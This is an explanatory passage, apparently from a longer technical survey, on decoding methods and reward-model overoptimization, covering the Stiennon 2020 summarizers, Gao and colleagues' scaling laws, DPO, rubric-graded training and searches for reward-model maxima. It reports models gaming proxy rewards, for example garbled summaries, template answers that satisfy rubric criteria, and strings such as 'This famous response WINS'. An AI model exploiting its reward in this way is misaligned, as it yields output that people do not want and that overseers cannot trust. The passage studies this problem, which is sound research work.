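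Being typical at every step is stricter than being typical overall, and it can exclude nearly all samples. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) defines a locally typical set, in which every token must be within some tolerance of the entropy. For the biased coin, heads is 0.22 nats from the entropy and tails is 1.98, so with any tolerance between these, the only locally typical list is all heads. Locally typical sampling with a threshold of 90% or less would produce that list every time, even though it lies outside the ordinary typical set at small tolerances. Looping text also meets the per-token condition, for a similar reason.

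Locally typical sampling takes far less computation than MBR decoding because it needs only one output and no measure of similarity. Repeated runs also give different answers, which suits fiction. But it returns a random draw without checking the finished text, so a sentence made of unremarkable words may be false. MBR decoding compares whole outputs and can discard a mistranslation that the other samples don't share, but it loses most of the model's variety, and its result is only as good as its measure of similarity.

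### When the minority is right

For questions with a short final answer, a common method is to sample several chains of reasoning and take a majority vote on their final answers. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) describes this as MBR decoding with a utility of 1 if two final answers agree and 0 otherwise. Unlike exact match on whole texts, this utility counts two samples as agreeing even if their reasoning is worded differently.

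The vote selects the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and with a hundred samples it wins about 99% of the time. With a reliable way to check answers, ten samples would be enough to find the right one 97% of the time, since $1-0.7^{10}\approx0.97$. Taking the highest score is therefore the better rule for a mathematical proof or a program with good tests.

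The same problem affects text whenever the best sample is unlike the others, as when only one translation gets an idiom right. The rule also can't combine the samples' strengths, because it has to select one of them. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) gets around this limit for answers with a suitable structure by computing the best consensus answer, even if no sample contains it. If the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error, for instance, the consensus is their average. There is no practical way to compute such an answer for free text.

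## Summarizers trained too hard against a reward model

In MBR decoding, a nonsensical output scores badly because it is unlike the other samples. Reinforcement learning lacks this safeguard because the reward model scores each output alone. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so an error in the reward can end up affecting nearly every sample. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) tested how far this training can go before people start to like the results less.

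### From better summaries to worse ones

Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started with a base model of 1.3 billion parameters, which they had already fine-tuned on summaries by the people who wrote the posts. They trained the reward model on about 47,000 comparisons in which a paid labeler chose the better of two summaries of a post. They then used PPO to train the base model, with a KL penalty of weight β.

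Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against the same reward model, each with a different value of β. With β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the KL divergence from the base model reached 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. It reached 250 nats in the most extreme model whose summaries they published.

Labelers compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The reward model's scores predict the results of these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. With light optimization, people liked the summaries better than before, as predicted. As optimization increased, actual preference fell increasingly far below the prediction. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, and the models with the best predicted results did worst with people.

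Moderate training worked well. For their final models, Stiennon and colleagues used a newer reward model and stopped training at a KL divergence of 18 nats for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 for a larger one. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size that didn't have this training. Longer summaries explain some, but not most, of the advantage.

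The same decline can occur with a reward that isn't learned. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to maximize ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### Summaries at a KL divergence of 250

One writer summed up a post by complaining that the landlord hadn't repaired a broken fridge. The model at 250 nats began its summary with "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest covers harm to the lease, some swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and unemployment follow this pattern, with the same misspelling of "thought" and the phrase "negatively effecting". Stiennon and colleagues call these summaries poor but note that they still give the rough gist of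 the posts.

The summaries are atypical in features a reader can count, such as misspellings and stock phrases. They are also improbable under the base model. As with the tilted coin, their average negative log probability under that model is the KL divergence plus the new model's entropy, so here it is at least 250 nats. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is at least 5 nats per token, about the same as choosing at random among 150 equally likely tokens at every step.

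A language model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries is very unlikely to be that uncertain about its own samples, so the optimized summaries are almost certainly too improbable to be in its typical set, like the list of all tails. This conclusion is an inference, because it depends on the base model's entropy, which the experiment doesn't report. Best-of-n could not get this far in practice. Its KL divergence is at most $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, so reaching 250 nats would take about $10^{109}$ draws.

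There is also good indirect evidence that the summaries lie outside the reward model's training data. That data contained human-written summaries, samples from supervised models, and outputs from a few lightly optimized models. The most strongly optimized of these was a best-of-63 procedure with a KL divergence of 3.2 nats. Nobody measured how far the strange summaries were from this data, but labelers had not judged any outputs from a model anywhere near 250 nats.

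The pleas for help may come from a bias in the reward. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries, the smaller reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher 66% of the time. More than half of the posts in the dataset came from a forum about relationships, where such questions are common, so a reward model could easily learn to treat a plea for help as a sign of a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the strange summaries, and they measured the bias in a later reward model than the one used to produce them.

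### Probability as a guide to quality

High probability does not reliably identify the best summaries, even though the worst ones are very improbable. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often labelers preferred the summary with the higher log probability under a supervised model. For pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, they preferred it about 60% of the time. For pairs from the larger model trained on human feedback, they preferred it 47% or 48% of the time, no better than chance. The larger reward model's scores still matched the labelers' preferences on 62% of those pairs.

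Length is probably part of the reason. In pairs of summaries from the feedback-trained model, the shorter one had the higher log probability about 70% of the time, while labelers slightly preferred the longer one. The model's training had stopped at 14 nats, so these pairs compare good summaries with slightly better ones. A minus log probability of 250 nats or more is still a sign that something has gone wrong.

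### A second reward model in place of the judges

People can't reasonably make anywhere near enough comparisons to measure the whole curve of rising and falling quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as the winner. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

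They describe the gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so $d$ grows in proportion to the change itself. The gains over the base model fit these two formulas well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but here β is the weight of the KL penalty.) The first term represents the gain, and the second represents the loss from over-optimization.

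For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to the base model's level at $d=a/b$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to the base level at $d=e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond the second distance in each case, the optimized model is worse than the base model, even though the proxy reward is still rising.

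Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold reward well. The formula for reinforcement learning must fail near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at $d=0$. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rises roughly in proportion to $d$.

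As the reward model's number of parameters grew, $b$ fell smoothly for both methods, while $a$ stayed about the same for reinforcement learning, so the peak was higher and came later. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, but only from about 2,000 upward. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times made no difference.

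Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to over-optimize faster. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

Adding a KL penalty did not lead to better models either. The gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

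Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same decline, which is one reason why a limit on KL divergence alone is a weak safeguard. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at the same average reward, human judges rated summaries from both methods about equally good, although the PPO models were further from the base model.

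Collecting new comparisons along the way should delay the decline. Suppose developers divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout, the gains from the stages add up to

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(a-b\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

This is $b\,d\log k$ more than in a single stage. Gao and colleagues calculated this but did not run the experiment. Stiennon and colleagues had worked similarly, and the comparisons for their final reward model included summaries from the models that had reached 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats.

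### Why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the proxy reward would not be enough to cause a decline. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with a proxy reward of $x$, the average gold reward is then

$$E[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}=x]=x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

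If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy reward is real and the other half is noise. The gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else is involved.

The researchers think the main cause is that optimization moves the outputs away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favoring length after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Their interpretation is plausible, but they measured the two rewards and the KL divergence, not how far the outputs were from the training data.

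One of their examples shows that over-optimized outputs can look normal. They asked a 1.2-billion-parameter model what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small reward model to choose from larger and larger sets of answers.

| Draws | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
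| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 100 draws, the highest-scoring answer changed from the right one to one about a tornado. The answers selected from more draws are also wrong, but they are fluent sentences from the base model, which had no further training. Even 30,000 draws correspond to a KL divergence of only 9.3 nats from the base model. If a kind of output has a base probability of $q$, best-of-n returns one with a probability of at most $nq$, so it will seldom return an output outside the typical set unless a fair number of ordinary samples also fall outside it. An output can therefore exploit the reward without being especially improbable under the base model.

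The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole slightly higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions don't follow the smooth average curve, and that a gold model doesn't measure the difference between its scores and what people want. Reward models may also share errors, in which case the true decline could start earlier than the measured one.

### Training without a separate reward model

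Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the language model directly on human choices. The formula for the tilted distribution implies a reward that is, apart from a constant, β times the log ratio of the new and old probabilities. DPO adjusts the language model so that this reward is higher for the chosen answers than for the rejected ones.

Direct alignment methods such as DPO over-optimize as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two variants on Reddit summarization, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of the constraint strength β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell. The most loosely constrained runs peaked after a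 quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest, when trained with the IPO variant, hardly declined.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic curve in $d$, fits about equally well. The results therefore support the general hump shape more than they support either formula.

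These methods don't use a reward model to score new outputs, so the decline needs a slightly different explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the training objective compares only outputs in the dataset and doesn't determine how likely the others become. Suppose there are three possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and annotators preferred A to B once and B to A once. The objective is satisfied as long as A and B remain equally likely. A model can therefore satisfy it by giving A and B half of the probability each, or by giving almost all of it to C, which no annotator judged, and splitting the rest equally between A and B.

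Rafailov and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which a small network made a series of choices among three actions and was trained on a single preference between two sequences. With all three methods, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, and the two compared sequences became less likely. In the language models, they measured a fall in the probability of the preferred summaries. The win rate rose at first as this probability fell, so the fall isn't harmful in itself. The toy experiment and the later drop in quality are grounds for inferring, but not direct evidence, that the probability went to poor summaries unlike the training data.

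### How much optimization a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the upper limit on the KL divergence.

The theory assumes a large set of possible responses with independent, normally distributed gold rewards of standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The base model chooses among the suitable ones without regard to their reward. Whatever method one uses to learn from the comparisons, the average gain is then at most

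$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof gives a separate limit for each of the two quantities. The limit from $K$ uses a general inequality, which states that the average of any quantity $f$ under the optimized model is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the base model. Let $f$ be $t$ times the reward, measured from its mean. The reward is normal under the base model, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

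$$\text{gain}\le\frac Kt+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ follows from counting responses. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the comparisons yields only the average reward. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The paper also constructs a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the combined limit.

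According to this theory, developers should let the KL divergence grow only to about $\log(pM)$. For the 47,000 comparisons in the 2020 summarization experiment, that limit would be only about 11 nats even if every response suited every prompt. The useful summarizers, at 14 and 18 nats, were roughly that size, and the one at 250 was far beyond it. The comparison is very rough because the theory is idealized and reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently.

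The theory, however, predicts a plateau rather than a decline. Its ideal proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response that appears in no comparison gets the average score. With that proxy, every model's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, so optimizing harder never does harm. A neural reward model extrapolates where it has no data, and may give an unfamiliar response a very high score instead of an average one. This difference from the ideal proxy would explain the decline.

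To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, which labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and could select from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached with any number of draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

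A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root is hardly better supported for that proxy. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, plain $\log M$ fit the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. In any case, returns diminish quickly, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000.

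The test also stopped at 8,192 draws, or 8 nats. Taken literally, the formula implies that the number of comparisons could have been the tighter limit for the largest dataset only if $p$ was below about 1 in 200. That may well be true of such varied prompts, but the study didn't measure $p$. It also didn't use human judges or train any language model against the proxies.

### Rubrics graded by a language model

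For questions without a single correct answer, developers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The proxy here is a general language model given instructions, not a trained reward model.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models this way on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive judge, both graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Sonnet's score served as the gold reward.

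On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Yang and colleagues argue that a judge that is merely too strict would lower the whole gold curve by a constant without bending it downward. But a judge's errors can also change as the answers change, so they also looked at the answers and the individual criteria. The cheaper judge made many errors, and in almost all of them it accepted a criterion that the stronger judge rejected.

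Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. These can satisfy general criteria common to many rubrics, such as good organization, without answering the question. Every late answer to a science question ran to the maximum length. Such answers differ from human writing in countable features, but they are nothing like the misspelled summaries from 2020. The trained model's entropy was also low, so the answers were highly predictable under that model. This loss of diversity is a problem in itself. The experiment did not measure how probable the answers were under the original model.

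Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a template no longer earned the same reward every time. On the science questions, omitting about half of the criteria cut the fall in the gold score from 21.5 points to 16.4. The peak was also slightly higher, at 69.8%. They ran each setting only once, but the gold score late in training was at least as high with the omissions as without them for all three model sizes and both subjects.

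## Scoring every one-word answer: what lies at a reward model's true maximum

Researchers can find the single-token answer with the highest reward by scoring every possible token, whereas experiments with trained models show only where optimization leads. Christian and colleagues did this for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", using ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000.

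### The highest-scoring words

The table gives some of the top answers for two small reward models, which the same developer trained on the same human preferences.

| Gemma-based model | Score | Llama-based model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.59 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| love | 4.34 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| sonder | 4.22 | .life | 3.00 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
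| miraculous | 3.88 | imagination | 2.84 |
| miracle | 3.86 | love | 2.28 |

Most of these are answers a person might give. An odd one is "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another is ".life", which looks like program code. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the Gemma-based model's scores imply that judges would choose "love" over "sonder" only 53% of the time.

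The average token scores −5.3 with the Gemma-based model and −6.8 with the Llama-based one. Their best answers score about seven and six standard deviations above average, respectively. The lowest-scoring tokens are mainly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and code fragments in the Llama-based one. Both models also give very low scores to some names of minority groups. Christian and colleagues attribute this to training data in which such names appear disproportionately often in rejected answers.

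Eight of the ten reward models give their highest score to some form of "love", one to "LIFE" and one to "freedom", so none has gibberish at its maximum. But one Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters gives its second-highest score to the token that marks the end of a text. That amounts to an empty answer and comes close to a failure familiar from machine translation. The model's twenty highest-scoring answers also include "InterruptedException", the name of a programming error.

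The winning word is not improbable either. Christian and colleagues also listed the most likely first tokens for ten Gemma language models. "Love" ranked first for four of the five models trained to follow instructions. For four of the five without that training, the top token was "The", which usually begins a longer answer. A reward model scores "The" as a complete answer, so its ranking and a language model's don't measure quite the same thing.

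### Comparison with human rankings

A reward model's top-scoring answer may look sensible and still differ from what people would choose. To check this, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items, which can be things, people or concepts, and pick the one they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among 7,530 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question asking for the single greatest thing, person or concept ever.

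On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as people did (Kendall's τ of 0.29, which is the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered oppositely). Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Among the 100 items that people ranked highest, the reward models agreed with people on only about 60% of pairs. Some drop is expected because these items are close in value, but optimization has to choose among items like these.

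Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while people ranked it 59th. One model ranked "Sports bra" first (2,167th among people), and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first (3,997th). The highest-scoring single token for these last two models was "LOVE", so a sensible maximum on one list of candidates doesn't guarantee a sensible maximum on another. The human ranking is an imperfect standard because the visitors were volunteers who also saw pictures and answered a somewhat different question.

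### Changing the question

Replacing "greatest" with "best" hardly changed the scores. Asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse them, because most tokens scored badly as answers to both questions. A few, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", scored well on both, so part of their scores probably comes from something other than their meaning.

Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with a list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). When the question was about the best thing, differences between positive words affected the reward more than differences between negative words. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed this reversal. Developers normally ask annotators which of two answers is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suspect that this makes reward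 models less sensitive to differences between bad answers, which would be a problem if the aim is to prevent harmful answers.

### Do common words score higher?

If common words get extra reward, the maximum shifts toward predictable text, as it does for a coin rewarded for heads. Christian and colleagues took word frequencies from a published count based on the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English, and tested whether reward rose with the logarithm of a word's frequency. Positive words are more common in English, so they repeated the test while controlling for how positive or negative each word was rated. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant positive relationship between reward and log frequency.

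| Question | Frequency alone | With the word's rating held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

For "best", most of the apparent frequency effect may therefore come from the link between frequency and positive meaning. The evidence for a separate frequency bias is strongest for "worst", where positive meaning cannot explain the effect.

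These counts measure how consistent the bias is, not how many points a common word gains. The bias must be weak compared with the effect of meaning, since "the" is far more common than "love" but isn't among any model's top answers, and the rare word "sonder" is near the top of one list. Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the language models on which developers build reward models, and that it may contribute to chatbots' generic style. The bias could also come from annotators who like familiar text.

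*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test for full-length answers. The test measures how probable an answer is per byte under one language model, subtracts the typical value under a panel of others, and correlates the difference with the reward. It would detect a reward model that favors a particular language model's style, but it would largely miss a general preference for common wording, because the subtraction removes whatever is probable under all the language models.

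### Values inherited from the base model

The two small reward models had the same developer and preference data, so their different top answers, "LOVE" and "freedom", probably come from the language models they were built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), using 54 versions of the question and two word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals and abilities ("freedom", "success"), and the other covers communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family").

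For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

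The language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training to follow instructions. To find the words that most distinguish the two families, the follow-up uses the reward $\log q(y)-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that a Gemma and a Llama model give to token $y$. DPO uses the same kind of log ratio.

This implied reward can have nonsense at its maximum even for single tokens. Suppose a junk token has a probability of $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-9}$ in the other. Its log ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. A word that rises from 1% to 50% has a log ratio of only 3.9. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

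$$\frac{p(y)+q(y)}{2}\,\big(\log q(y)-\log p(y)\big)$$

The junk token's value is now about $3\times10^{-9}$, and the real word's is about 1. With this weighting, "Freedom" came first in a comparison of a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, and "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a pair of asterisks. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. DPO's implied reward has no such weighting, so a search for its maximum could return the same kind of junk token.

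In a controlled experiment in the follow-up, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on a Llama and a Gemma model with identical settings and data, and scored the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models on agency and communion words narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but did not close the one between either of these models and a model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family.

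*The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that the dialect of a prompt affects the scores of two reward models from the same developer, Skywork, differently. It compared the rewards for the same answer to a prompt written in standard American English and in African American English. The standard version raised the reward by 0.32 points in a Qwen-based model and made no significant difference in a Llama-based one. The two models also differ in size, so the base model may not be the only cause.

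In the reward models trained for the follow-up, the highest-scoring answer of length one was not always sensible. At the end of training on the 77,000 pairs, the Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "Wonder". The Llama-based model gave it to "groot", which is Dutch for "large" and also the name of a comic-book character. The Qwen-based model gave it to "ERCHANTABILITY", most of a word that appears in the warranty disclaimers of software licences. Early in training, the Llama-based model's top answer had been "imagination" and the Qwen-based model's had been "Instruction", so further training on human preferences replaced an ordinary word with an odd one in both models.

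### Longer answers

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about $1.7\times10^{16}$ three-token strings and $10^{108}$ twenty-token strings, too many to score exhaustively. Christian and colleagues therefore used the token-swapping search for longer answers, and only on the small Gemma-based reward model. The search keeps the number of tokens fixed and may stop at a string that no single swap improves, so the true maximum may be higher than the scores it finds.

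The best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.59. Adding two asterisks on each side made a three-token answer that scored 9.05. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that judges would choose the version with asterisks about 99% of the time, but people are unlikely to care that much about a few formatting characters. A search from a different starting string found an answer built around "LIFE" that scored 9.45, so the first search had not reached the maximum.

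For strings of about twenty tokens, Christian and colleagues dropped the request for a one-word answer. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, the highest-scoring string they found was the ungrammatical one that ends by wishing a friend cheers. It scored 9.68, only slightly above the best three-token score, but the prompts differ, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, one search ended with a string that includes "PHD HERE" and "This famous response WINS", wording that seems suited to impressing a judge rather than answering the question.

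The follow-up treats these searches as preliminary evidence that the results for single tokens carry over to longer answers. Love and the subjectivity of the question do appear as themes at every length, but the form doesn't carry over. The best single tokens are mostly real words, while many of the best longer strings are ungrammatical.

The growing number of candidates could explain this by itself. Suppose that, at any length, one nonsense string in a billion scores above every sensible answer. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would then probably contain no such string, but about 17 million three-token strings would qualify. The real error rate is unknown and probably changes with length, but it would have to fall extremely fast as length grows for the highest-scoring paragraph to be sensible.

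One of Christian and colleagues' searches started from a fluent reply, which said that there is no objectively best thing and that everyone has their own preferences. By swapping tokens, the search turned this reasonable answer into one that no careful writer would produce, ending with "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". The reward model scored the new answer higher, at 9.34. Christian and colleagues did not compare their search results with the best fluent answers a person or a chatbot could write.

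## Probability against reward in aligned language models

A search for the highest reward can turn a fluent answer into an ungrammatical one, but we can infer little from this about how reward and probability are related among ordinary outputs. Optimization makes text more predictable if higher-scoring outputs tend to be more probable under the base model, and stranger if they tend to be less probable. Researchers studied this relationship first with human ratings and later with aligned models, which are language models trained on human preferences.

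### Human ratings at different probabilities

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations of short prompts on a five-point scale. The continuations were 30 tokens long and covered a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58, or −1.9 nats per token, and then fell. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation with a log probability of −74 was reasonable, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt. For another prompt, a continuation at −229 was gibberish.

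When Zhang and colleagues sampled freely from the model, 99.5% of the samples for one prompt had log probabilities below −58, so the best-rated text was more probable than nearly everything the model normally writes. They also tried discarding samples above −58 and favouring the more probable of the rest. This did worse than ordinary token-by-token sampling methods, so probability was a poor way to select good text even after they excluded the worst range.

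In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed that text seems human when its negative log probability is close to the entropy of human language. They tested this on stories from a version of GPT-2 and news summaries from BART. For each prompt, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 samples. Five annotators rated 200 examples from each decoding method on scales from 0 to 7.

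The human-written stories and the best-rated model stories clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated ones were mostly too predictable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher on average than texts outside that range. But fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the improbable side of the range, so the evidence mainly concerns text that is too predictable. Zhang and colleagues' peak, at the predictable edge of what GPT-2 writes, also fits the hypothesis only loosely.

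### The trade-off in a reward-trained model

Neither study used a model trained on a reward. Tan and colleagues did, and they also derived a relationship between reward and probability from the tilted distribution. Its logarithm is

$$\log\pi_\beta(y)=\log\pi_0(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z$$

Now draw $N$ outputs from the optimized model and average both sides. By the argument behind the typical set, the average of $\log\pi_\beta$ is close to $-H$, where $H$ is the optimized model's entropy. Therefore

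$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_0(y_i)+\frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r(y_i)\approx\log Z-H$$

The right side is constant, and by Chebyshev's inequality, the left side differs from it by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $V/(N\varepsilon^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of $\log\pi_\beta(y)$. Tan and colleagues prove that $H$ and $V$ are finite for Transformers and that this probability shrinks exponentially with $N$. They conclude that average log probability falls linearly as average reward rises, by $1/\beta$ nats per point of reward.

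To test this, Tan and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, along with the base model and reward model from its training. They combined five sampling rules with five temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. Temperature controls how random sampling is, and values above 1 make improbable tokens more common. For each of the 25 schemes, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers then built 2,000 large collections per scheme by drawing repeatedly from that scheme's 2,000 answers, and compared the collections' averages.

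The correlation between average log probability and average reward was −0.93 across collections, while the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, was +0.38 across single answers.

With a model trained by DPO, the correlation between collections was −0.97. That result is weaker evidence because the experiment had no separate reward model, so Tan and colleagues calculated the reward from the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's. Since the base probability is in the denominator, a negative correlation partly follows from this definition.

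### Simpson's paradox

Tan and colleagues explain the opposite signs as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which the relationship between two quantities reverses when one compares groups instead of individuals, or looks within groups instead of across them. They take the idea from *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024), which compares translations of the same sentence. The table shows three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", with scores out of 25 based on errors that human raters marked.

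| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
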